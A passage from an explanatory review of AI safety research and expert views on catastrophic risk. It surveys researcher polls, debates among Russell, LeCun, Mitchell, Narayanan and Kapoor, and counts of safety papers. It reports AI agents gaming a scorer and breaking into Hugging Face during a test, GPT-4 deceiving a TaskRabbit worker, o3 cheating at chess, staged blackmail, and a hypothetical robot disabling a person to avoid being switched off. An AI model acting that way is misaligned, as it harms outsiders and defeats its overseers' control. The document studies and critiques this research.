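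The investigation only partly shows how close this came to a catastrophe. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", even though they put great effort into fooling the scorer. They were trying to pass a test, and the investigators report no plan to gain lasting power over people. Activity on the message board fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended. But the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems lasted longer, and METR did not examine that part or the company's safeguards, so readers can't tell from its report how hard the agents were to stop.

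Another investigator, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. The investigation makes one part of this prediction about future systems more plausible, because it shows that a narrow goal can lead agents to attack an outsider with no part in their task. The prediction also depends on future agents being able to do far more damage and on their developers failing to stop them in time.

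### Are researchers seeing what they expect to see?

Other experimenters have tested whether models deliberately underperform, hide their aims or resist shutdown, and report that some do in certain scenarios. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that much of this research is not rigorous enough to support strong claims in either direction. All 12 authors worked at the British government's AI Security Institute, which studies these risks, and they say they want better methods because they take the risks seriously.

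"Lessons from a Chimp" compares research on AI scheming to earlier research on apes and language. In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams taught chimpanzees to sign. One chimpanzee, Washoe, became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers were fond of her, recorded the most impressive moments and didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped for success with his own chimpanzee, later went through the recordings of every session. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs, and that much of the signing was repetition to get food or tickles. Funding for the research collapsed afterwards.

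Summerfield and colleagues first object to using anecdotes as evidence. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit by claiming to be blind, to get the worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out computers. People often repeat this story as evidence that AI systems will scheme against us, but less often mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. Outsiders can't check what other hints the model had, because the full exchange isn't public.

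Missing controls are another problem. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of its games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as good evidence of cheating. But the study also counted some unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, when the model may just have played badly. Other experiments give a model conflicting instructions inside a menacing story. A model might also waver if it were told to recommend one dessert and given information that another was better, which would not suggest a threat to humanity.

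If a researcher writes a story in which blackmail is the only way for a model to reach its goal, and the model then writes a blackmail message, it may be resisting people's control or just following the plot. Summerfield and colleagues say that researchers seldom explain in advance which results would distinguish these two possibilities. The experiment does show that the model can produce blackmail, but it gives little idea of how often the model would do so in ordinary use.

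Critics also object to describing models as if they were people, because this can make a modest finding sound like proof of a hidden mind. One paper says that models often "know" when somebody is testing them, because they can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real conversations. But that ability doesn't show that a model knows when it is being tested itself, just as sorting indoor photographs from outdoor ones doesn't show that a program knows whether its own computer is indoors.

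These criticisms apply to some experiments on misalignment and misuse more than others. The CoinRun experiment largely avoids them because Langosco and colleagues compared their system with one that ignores the coin, tested a rival explanation and defined "goal" by behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues themselves cite goal misgeneralization as one reason to think scheming is possible in theory. Betley's comparisons with secure and educational code also answer the objection about controls, although the term "misalignment" can suggest a more unified motive than troubling chat answers can establish.

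Almost none of the criticism applies to Hong's trial, because it was randomised, had a comparison group and judged physical samples. Its weakness is the small number of successes. Chen and colleagues counted how often their methods worked and tested them on unseen questions, but they also relied on Petri, whose simulated scenarios are open to the complaint about theory. A model that behaves better in these simulations may have become safer, or just better at handling simulations. In their work on the larger models, the researchers tried to guard against this by rejecting methods that made a model more likely to recognise a test.

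METR's investigation came a year after the criticism, and it avoids relying on a single striking story by counting messages and examining about 1,300 transcripts. It still describes agents as expressing "great excitement" and explains their reasons for joining the attack. Those reasons come from text that the models produce while working, and researchers disagree about how faithfully such text reflects what causes a model's behaviour. The disagreement doesn't affect the finding that the agents broke into Hugging Face, or how serious that was for the company, but it matters more for preventing another attack. If the agents attacked because their tasks were impossible, checking the tasks might help a great deal, but if training had made them persist whatever the consequences, the next attack could begin with a task that has nothing wrong with it.

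## How do machine learning researchers divide over catastrophic risk?

Machine learning researchers have argued publicly about catastrophic risk since at least 2015. In large surveys, at least half of respondents give AI a 5% or greater chance of causing human extinction or something similarly bad. But researchers disagree about how soon dangerous systems might arrive and whether other harms deserve more attention. Some of the field's most famous members think the worry is mistaken.

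### Were "real" AI researchers worried?

By early 2015, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had all said publicly that advanced AI might be dangerous. None of them was an AI researcher, and several journalists replied that the people who built AI weren't worried. They often quoted Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford, built it at Google and become chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu.

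In an interview carried in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people might settle Mars in a few hundred years and start dying of pollution there, but nobody could do anything useful about it now. He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016. According to Fortune (2016), he didn't object to a committee studying the question, "but I don't want to be on it".

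Ng said that the danger was far away and that he couldn't see how to work on it productively. The second claim is easier to check now. "The Off-Switch Game" came out in 2016, and by 2021 Langosco and colleagues had demonstrated goal misgeneralization. But the experiments on chatbots needed models that didn't exist in 2015, so there was good reason to wait on some of the work.

In *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered the journalists with his own list of ten living researchers, along with Turing and Good. He included only prominent professors and industry scientists, among them Stuart Russell, Shane Legg, Marcus Hutter and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning. The list refuted the claim that no serious researcher was concerned, but it couldn't show how common the concern was. Alexander also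 counted researchers with strong views about a coming "singularity", or runaway technological change, even if they didn't fear it. One of the ten, the roboticist Hans Moravec, expected machines to end human dominance and welcomed this.

Alexander thought the two sides were closer than competing lists of researchers made them look. He quoted Yann LeCun, then the head of Facebook's AI laboratory and probably the most vocal sceptic, as saying that people should design precautions even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off. Both sides wanted a few capable people to start working on the problem, and neither wanted to ban AI research. They disagreed about whether there would still be time to deal with it once it appeared.

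Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter with a poll. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a single question to 193 of its fellows, whom it chooses for their sustained contributions to the field. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records the 80 answers:

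| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. But he had asked only when they expected superintelligence. A fellow who expected it in 40 years would have given the same answer whether they feared it or looked forward to it.

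Russell answered "more than 25 years" but objected to being counted as unconcerned. In their reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They pointed out that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had earlier surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and that more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad.

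This question was more relevant, but the evidence was thin because only 29 of the 100 researchers had replied. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a later preprint of Müller and Bostrom's paper, reprints their invitation. They told the researchers that the results would go into a book by Bostrom with "Dangers" in its subtitle, which may have put some sceptics off replying. They also warned that the results would reflect researchers' views only if nearly everybody answered.

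In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he still thought his poll had contributed useful data.

### What larger surveys found

AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley led by Katja Grace, ran a much better survey in the same year as Etzioni's poll. The 352 respondents had all published at leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad", for which the survey's example was human extinction, and a 20% chance that it would be extremely good.

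Grace's team also showed respondents an excerpt from Russell's argument about highly advanced AI. About 70% agreed that it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But more than 60% thought that working on it then was less valuable than work on other AI problems, so many respondents agreed with both Russell and Ng.

The 2023 survey was the largest in the series, with 2,778 respondents who had published in six leading venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the results in a peer-reviewed journal article, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who saw this version, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*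 (2026), which reused the question. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

Other respondents got one of two variants at random. One asked about extinction or disempowerment within the next hundred years, and the median answer was 5%. The other asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and the median answer was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so it can't be likelier than all the ways combined. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the gap shows how rough the answers are.

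Wording affects predicted dates much more. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every job. The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of each.

| Survey carried out | Respondents | Every task | Every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
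| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Jobs are made up of tasks, so the dates for tasks and jobs should be close together, but they are always more than 50 years apart. Both dates have moved earlier since 2022. That shift is better evidence that opinion has changed than either date is of when machines will reach this level.

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. Grace answers such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people left in protest at the questions on extinction. She accepts that AI safety researchers were probably keener to take part. But the median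 estimate was also 5% among people who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

Even if the bias was extreme, the survey is enough to refute the claim that only outsiders worry about catastrophic risk. About half of the respondents, or around 1,400 published researchers, put the risk at 5% or more. If all of the roughly 17,000 people who didn't respond thought the risk was zero, those 1,400 would still be about 7% of the researchers contacted.

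AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) reports the results of the fourth survey, which researchers answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports that about 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied. The median answer to the main question about extinction doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People making rough guesses tend to choose round numbers like 5% and 10%, so the median can double when a small share of them move from one to the other. Across all versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, just enough to make the median 10%.

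These researchers disagree on a remedy. When asked what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than now, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. They agreed more about safety research, with 72% wanting more of it.

The researchers surveyed worried more about other harms from AI than about extinction. Portfolio reports that 83% thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted about AI helping to spread false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which had a response rate of 4%, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher can consistently give extinction a 10% chance and worry more about deepfakes, which already exist. The surveys show that many researchers take catastrophe seriously, but not that they regard it as the main subject of AI safety.

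Experts can give much higher estimates when survey questions mention "catastrophe" but not extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts rated 24 kinds of risk. For 18 of those risks, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% if people carry on as usual. But the examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and financial losses that large could occur without anybody dying.

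### Why experts disagree

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 111 AI experts fell into two broad groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people may be unable to control. Even so, 78% of all the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Only 21% of the experts in Field's survey had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field concludes that many people highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the main arguments about safety. This may explain some of the disagreement, but skepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, because people usually stop reading about a subject they find unconvincing. Unfamiliarity doesn't always produce a low estimate, since AI Impacts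 found the same median risk among people who had thought little about the matter. Some people who know the arguments well also remain unconvinced, such as David Thorstad, who has studied instrumental convergence closely and thinks its defenders haven't made their case.

Field also cites about 100 interviews by Vael Gates, who found that machine learning researchers preferred technical material written by other machine learning researchers to more philosophical writing. The charge that AI safety is mere philosophy may therefore keep researchers from reading the arguments, whether or not the arguments are good.

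Researchers also disagree about how fast AI could improve. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities divided over whether AI systems that improve AI could set off an intelligence explosion. If they could, people might have very little time to correct mistakes. Whether there would be enough time for that was already the main point of dispute in 2015.

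### Are AI researchers good forecasters?

Publishing in machine learning shows that someone understands how to build and test AI systems, but predicting a catastrophe also requires judgments about politics, business, biology and how people respond to warnings. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained and can learn from mistakes, while a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance gets no feedback. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

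Experts have also been wrong about nearer and simpler questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a panel predicted AI scores on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

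Experts underestimated AI's abilities, but it doesn't follow that they also underestimate its danger. More capable systems could do more harm, but they could also help defend against it. Still, the experts' mistake makes it harder to accept confident claims that dangerous AI is decades away, even from distinguished researchers.

The format of a question also affects forecasts. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, the average answer was 17 years away. When they gave the years and asked for the probabilities, the forecasts reached 50% at 34 years.

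### What signatures and personal estimates show

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, but Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, did not.

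The statement is good evidence that leading machine learning researchers, and not only philosophers, were willing to speak about extinction under their own names. It can't show what share of the field agrees, because nobody counted the people who saw it and declined to sign. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it as sincerely as someone who puts it at 50%. The statement doesn't specify how or when AI might cause extinction, or what anyone should do.

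Individual estimates are more specific but vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists figures of 0% for LeCun, about 50% for Hinton and almost 100% for Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy, taken from a list kept by a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. In September 2026 Hinton gave a lower figure for a shorter period, telling the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

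Several people with inside knowledge warned of catastrophic risk in the same month. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Palisade Research, a nonprofit, released interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high.

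Palisade found these people through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. The interviews show what some well-informed people believe, but AI Impacts' surveys are a better guide to how common such beliefs are.

### LeCun on language models and the urge to dominate

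LeCun thinks that making language models bigger will not produce human-level intelligence, because they lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds a different kind of system, which would predict the results of possible actions and choose the actions that best meet an objective within built-in limits.

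One of his arguments is mathematical. A language model produces text in small pieces. Suppose each piece has a probability *e* of sending the answer off course, the errors are independent, and the model can never recover. The chance that an answer of *n* pieces stays on course is then

(1 − *e*)^*n*

If *e* is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 pieces has a 37% chance of staying on course, and one of 10,000 pieces has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance. On these assumptions, long tasks would almost always fail.

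But models can recover from mistakes. A coding agent can run its program, see an error message and try again. In April 2026, the best AI models succeeded about 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour and a half, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Such a success rate would be very unlikely if every mistake were permanent. LeCun's broader claim is harder to dismiss, because software gives an agent quick and exact feedback that the physical world often doesn't. Other researchers share his doubts. In an October 2026 poll of 103 published AI researchers, reported in PlayTech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52% said that human-level general AI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

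Even if LeCun is right about language models, this only delays the danger, since he is trying to build more capable systems himself. He doesn't fear those systems because he thinks intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. In his view, humans have that desire because they evolved as social animals, and engineers have no need to build it into a machine.

In a 2019 online exchange with LeCun, Russell argued that a robot could disable a person without any wish to dominate. In his example, the robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, which is worth 1 point. There is a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, so its expected score is 0.95. If it can disable that person first, it will, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, and removing that risk raises its expected score to 1.

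LeCun replied that only a foolish designer would build such a robot, and that adding a penalty for harming people would fix it. In this example, any penalty above 0.05 would be enough. The dispute is therefore about whether designers can anticipate the necessary penalties, or add the ones they missed before the damage is serious. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows how much can go wrong when an objective leaves something out, and that regular correction can prevent it.

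OpenAI's agents had no evolved instinct for power and still broke into Hugging Face to help themselves pass a test. The attack supports Russell on this point, but it doesn't show that LeCun's proposed systems would do the same.

### Mitchell on what intelligence means

Melanie Mitchell argued alongside LeCun and against Bengio and Max Tegmark in a 2023 public debate on existential risk. She questions the idea of superintelligence, arguing that human intelligence depends on having a body, living among other people and sharing a culture, so progress on narrow tasks need not be progress towards a general mind. People who fear superintelligence often imagine intelligence instead as a single quantity that a machine could have more of. In her 2021 paper "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think", Mitchell also warned that words such as "understand" and "learn" lead researchers to overestimate what their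 programs do.

She has experimental evidence that high scores can mislead. In 2025 she and her colleagues gave AI models puzzles that required working out the rule that changes one grid of coloured squares into another. When the puzzles came as text, the best models were about as accurate as people. But when the researchers asked for the rules, the models often gave ones based on superficial features of the grids, and they described the intended idea less often than people did.

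However, a machine can be dangerous without humanlike concepts. An agent can find a security flaw through an odd shortcut, for example. Dafoe and Russell say the risk comes from a powerful optimisation process whose effects may be unpredictable and irreversible, rather than from a machine that develops a malevolent mind.

Mitchell's results are relevant to both sides because they give a reason to doubt that AI systems will soon outthink humanity in every respect, and also a reason not to trust them with important decisions. A system that relies on shortcuts may fail when it meets something new, which would make a successful takeover less likely. But a shortcut can also cause goal misgeneralization, as it did with the simulated mouse and the yellow gem.

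### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned buildings and working practices around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly even when technology advances quickly.

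Narayanan and Kapoor think this will be especially true where mistakes are dangerous. American hospitals adopted a program to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but researchers found that it missed about two thirds of cases. Failures like this make buyers and regulators more careful. For the same reason, they doubt that anyone would give great power to a machine that takes its instructions too literally, since it would have failed at many smaller jobs first.

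They also distinguish a system's capabilities from its power, and argue that people can keep controlling how much power it has. Since nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, they favour making society more resilient, for example by improving computer security and strengthening the institutions that respond to emergencies. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, because everyone would then depend on those few to make no mistakes.

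Bengio doubts that people will have decades to adapt. According to International Business Times, he said that climate change gave humanity a long time to respond but AI may not. He told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon".

The Hugging Face incident is a problem for part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Slow adoption protects a hospital from a bad product it hasn't bought, but Hugging Face was attacked by agents that it hadn't adopted and that OpenAI was still testing. An AI company can also use a new model in its own research long before most customers have it.

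But the incident didn't end in catastrophe, and resilience is a sensible response. Better isolation, faster detection and stronger security at other companies would help whether AI is a normal technology or something much more dangerous. The two sides differ most over whether such measures would still work against systems far more capable than those of 2026.

### Biology and falsifiability

Other sceptics object that predictions of extinction leave out the details. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon who also has a doctorate in microbiology, considers the idea that an AI system might create a virus to kill everyone. He says designing the virus would not be enough, because somebody would have to assemble it in the right order and at the right temperature, and one mistake could ruin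 it. If this were easy, he argues, drug design would be too.

Hinton includes viruses among the ways AI could kill people, but says there are "countless" others. Ruling out one route would not rule out the danger, although a long list of routes is not evidence that any of them would work. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives Xing some support, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models.

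Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects in the same article that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could prove them wrong. Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligent machine would kill everyone, and no amount of good news can disprove a prediction that has no date or mechanism. The opposite prediction, that people will always stay in control, has much the same weakness, because near misses wouldn't disprove it.

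Researchers can test some of the steps in between by checking whether models pursue unintended goals, whether they hide their actions from a monitor, and whether a safeguard that works on one model also works on a more capable one. If safeguards kept working as models improved, that would be evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor, and if they failed more often, it would be evidence for Bengio and Hinton.

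## Does the research record support defining the whole field by catastrophe?

The surveys show what machine learning researchers believe about catastrophe, but not what AI safety researchers study. Several teams have tried to find that out by counting papers. Their totals differ enormously, mainly because the teams defined AI safety differently.

### What the papers are about

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research. Gyevnar was at Edinburgh's school of informatics, and Kasirzadeh works in philosophy and software at Carnegie Mellon. They searched two large indexes of academic publications, Web of Science and Scopus, finishing on 1 November 2023. They looked for papers whose title, abstract or keywords included a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word about building,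 running or retiring a system, such as "design" or "deploy".

The search produced 2,666 papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, a method called snowball sampling. They then excluded papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give the need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use. They sorted the remaining 383 by the risks each paper addresses.

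| Risk | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | 110 | A classifier learns from wrongly labelled pictures |
| Lack of monitoring | 72 | Nobody can tell how a model reached its decision |
| System misspecification | 66 | Designers misunderstand what the system needs to do |
| Lack of control enforcement | 57 | An agent's goals differ from what people want |
| Unsafe exploration | 54 | A robot tries something dangerous while learning |
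| Adversarial attacks | 49 | Somebody alters an input to cause a mistake |
| Changing conditions | 47 | A system meets situations unlike its training |
| Undesirable behaviour | 20 | An agent takes over its own reward signal |

The numbers add up to 475 because some papers address more than one risk. About 29% of the papers deal with noise and outliers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mention papers directly about existential risk only in the smallest group. However, the 57 papers on control include work on goals that diverge from human preferences, a central topic in research on catastrophe.

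They also sorted the papers by method. Just over half either develop and test algorithms or train simulated agents, and only 15 of the 383 are purely philosophical. This is strong evidence that AI safety isn't a branch of philosophy. But most of the technical papers aren't about catastrophe, so they give little support to defining the field that way.

### What the search missed

The review probably undercounts research on catastrophe because its search terms didn't include "catastrophic", "existential", "deception" or "shutdown". The title of Turner's paper, "Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power", contains none of the three required word beginnings, so the search could find it only if the abstract or keywords contained one. "Robust", on the other hand, is a common word in statistics for methods that tolerate bad data, which may partly explain why noise ranked first.

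Li's exam on hazardous knowledge, the insecure-code experiments and Google DeepMind's plan for severe harm all came out after November 2023, too late for Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review. They acknowledge that the review is a snapshot and leaves out most preprints and all forum posts, where AI safety researchers often publish first. They tried to compensate with snowball sampling, but that supplied only about 4% of the papers they screened.

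The same two researchers later filled part of the gap. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) added 1,397 papers, including preprints, from 35 organisations and some individual researchers. The organisations included Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. With the original 383, this made 1,780 safety papers up to July 2025.

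System misspecification, which here includes poor design choices and misleading tests, replaced noise and outliers in first place. "Catastrophic" was among the words that appeared almost only in the safety papers when they were compared with a matching set of 1,770 papers on AI ethics. But 78% of the safety papers came from organisations and people the researchers had chosen because of their work on safety, and a different list might have changed the ranking again. In addition, one person assigned all the categories, working from titles and abstracts.

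The 2026 study's main purpose was to find problems that the safety and ethics papers share. It identifies seven:

- models that people can't interpret or explain
- misunderstandings of what a system can or should do
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- a lack of openness about training data
- changes in data after training
- malicious use

The two groups often ask different questions about the same problem. An ethics researcher might ask whether someone refused a loan can act on the explanation, while a safety researcher might ask which calculations inside the model produced the refusal. By one measure, the safety papers have also grown closer in meaning to the ethics papers over time. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may have caused some of this by making scientific prose more uniform.

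### Two research communities

Roytburg and Miller studied who works with whom in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. The safety-only papers made up about 3% of all the papers searched.

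Among people with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of co-author links joined researchers in the same category. This is more separation than chance alone would produce, and Roytburg and Miller call it a schism. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the two communities, but the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. Nearly all of this concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, regardless of which authors work on safety. However, 51% of the authors with two or more papers had matched keywords from both lists.

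The keywords also can't show a researcher's motive. A paper on fooling image classifiers could count as safety research whether its author worries about car crashes or extinction. Roytburg and Miller describe safety research as centred on existential risk and trace it to "philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky", but their method can't show that the researchers who wrote those 2,874 papers share this concern. None of the three studies gives the share of AI safety research that is about catastrophe. Finding it would require reading each paper to see whether catastrophe affected the work or only the introduction.

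### How many people work on AI safety?

A forum post, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time workers do technical AI safety research and another 500 do non-technical work. The estimate starts from a spreadsheet of known organisations. The same writer's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the technical workforce doubled in three years while the non-technical workforce grew fivefold.

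A list like this misses any organisation its compiler hasn't heard of, and it could easily miss a professor with two students working on robustness. When a reader named some missing organisations, the writer replied that they had never come up in the search. In an earlier discussion, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, the writer also suspected that the number of academics was growing faster than that of people at new organisations with ties to effective altruism, so the true total could be much higher.

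Roytburg and Miller's data contain 9,634 authors whose papers matched only safety keywords, about 16 times the estimate of 600. The gap is partly because they counted anyone with even one paper in six years, including people who spent only a few weeks on it. The rest comes largely from different definitions of AI safety. A minister who asked how many technical researchers work on AI safety could get either figure, and would probably reach opposite conclusions about whether the field needs more money depending on which one it was.

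### Who checks the work?

In their 2024 study "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety", Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Its members are interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the far future. The study examines the community's online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Members have since spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. According to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where the team worked, this "ensures their continued input into global discourse about AI".

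These activities can reinforce one another. A student might learn about the danger on a forum, get career advice from the same community and then apply for its grants. In 2022 much of the new money came from the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried financed until his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. Prizes give sponsors another way to steer research. For example, the Center for AI Safety offered $250,000 for new benchmarks that assess and reduce AI risks, according to its *Field Building* page. Such competitions may also attract outsiders who don't know any of the sponsors.

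Ahmed and colleagues deliberately studied only this community, so they can't show that it is more closed than other fields. Funders influence research in medicine too, but a small field with few major funders has fewer people who could notice a shared mistake.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given over $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. Transformer discloses that the foundation is also its main funder. The article also describes close personal and professional ties between safety researchers and the companies they study. For example, a founder and several researchers at METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, came from leading AI companies. Their experience helps them understand the systems but also makes them less independent.

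The article reports three reasons David Krueger heard from safety researchers outside universities for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy. Somebody who expects human-level AI in two years may also not want to spend months preparing a paper. Not publishing in these venues leads to duplicated work. Language-processing researchers complained to Transformer that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods.

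AI companies review their own papers, but not always for accuracy. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers mainly for how they would make the company look. A former researcher there said the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. Both accounts are anonymous and come from one company, but if they are right, commercial pressure could hide evidence of danger while a close-knit community exaggerates it.

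Ordinary peer review is unpaid and slow, and some reviewers have ChatGPT do it for them, a practice that the machine learning conference ICML has condemned. *An alignment journal coming soon*, written by the planned journal's founders, calls peer review of alignment research "particularly fragmented". Conferences and journals serve some kinds of alignment research, but other kinds lack suitable reviewers.

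Even so, a good deal of research motivated by concern about catastrophe has passed the same review as other machine learning papers. NeurIPS accepted Turner's theorems on power and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's on incomplete objectives. ICML accepted the CoinRun experiments, Li's exam, and a 2024 paper by Ryan Greenblatt and three co-authors on keeping AI systems safe even if they try to subvert the safeguards. ICLR accepted the argument by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann. These acceptances are evidence against the claim that the whole subject avoids outside scrutiny.

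Peer review checks individual results more than the argument that connects them to catastrophe. Reviewers could accept Langosco's paper after checking that the character really ran past the coin, without agreeing that a similar fault could end in catastrophe. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's paper is a partial exception, because the paper is itself that argument. The plans that connect many results to severe harm, such as those by Shah's and Bengio's teams, are mostly preprints.

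### Does the broad definition explain the field better?

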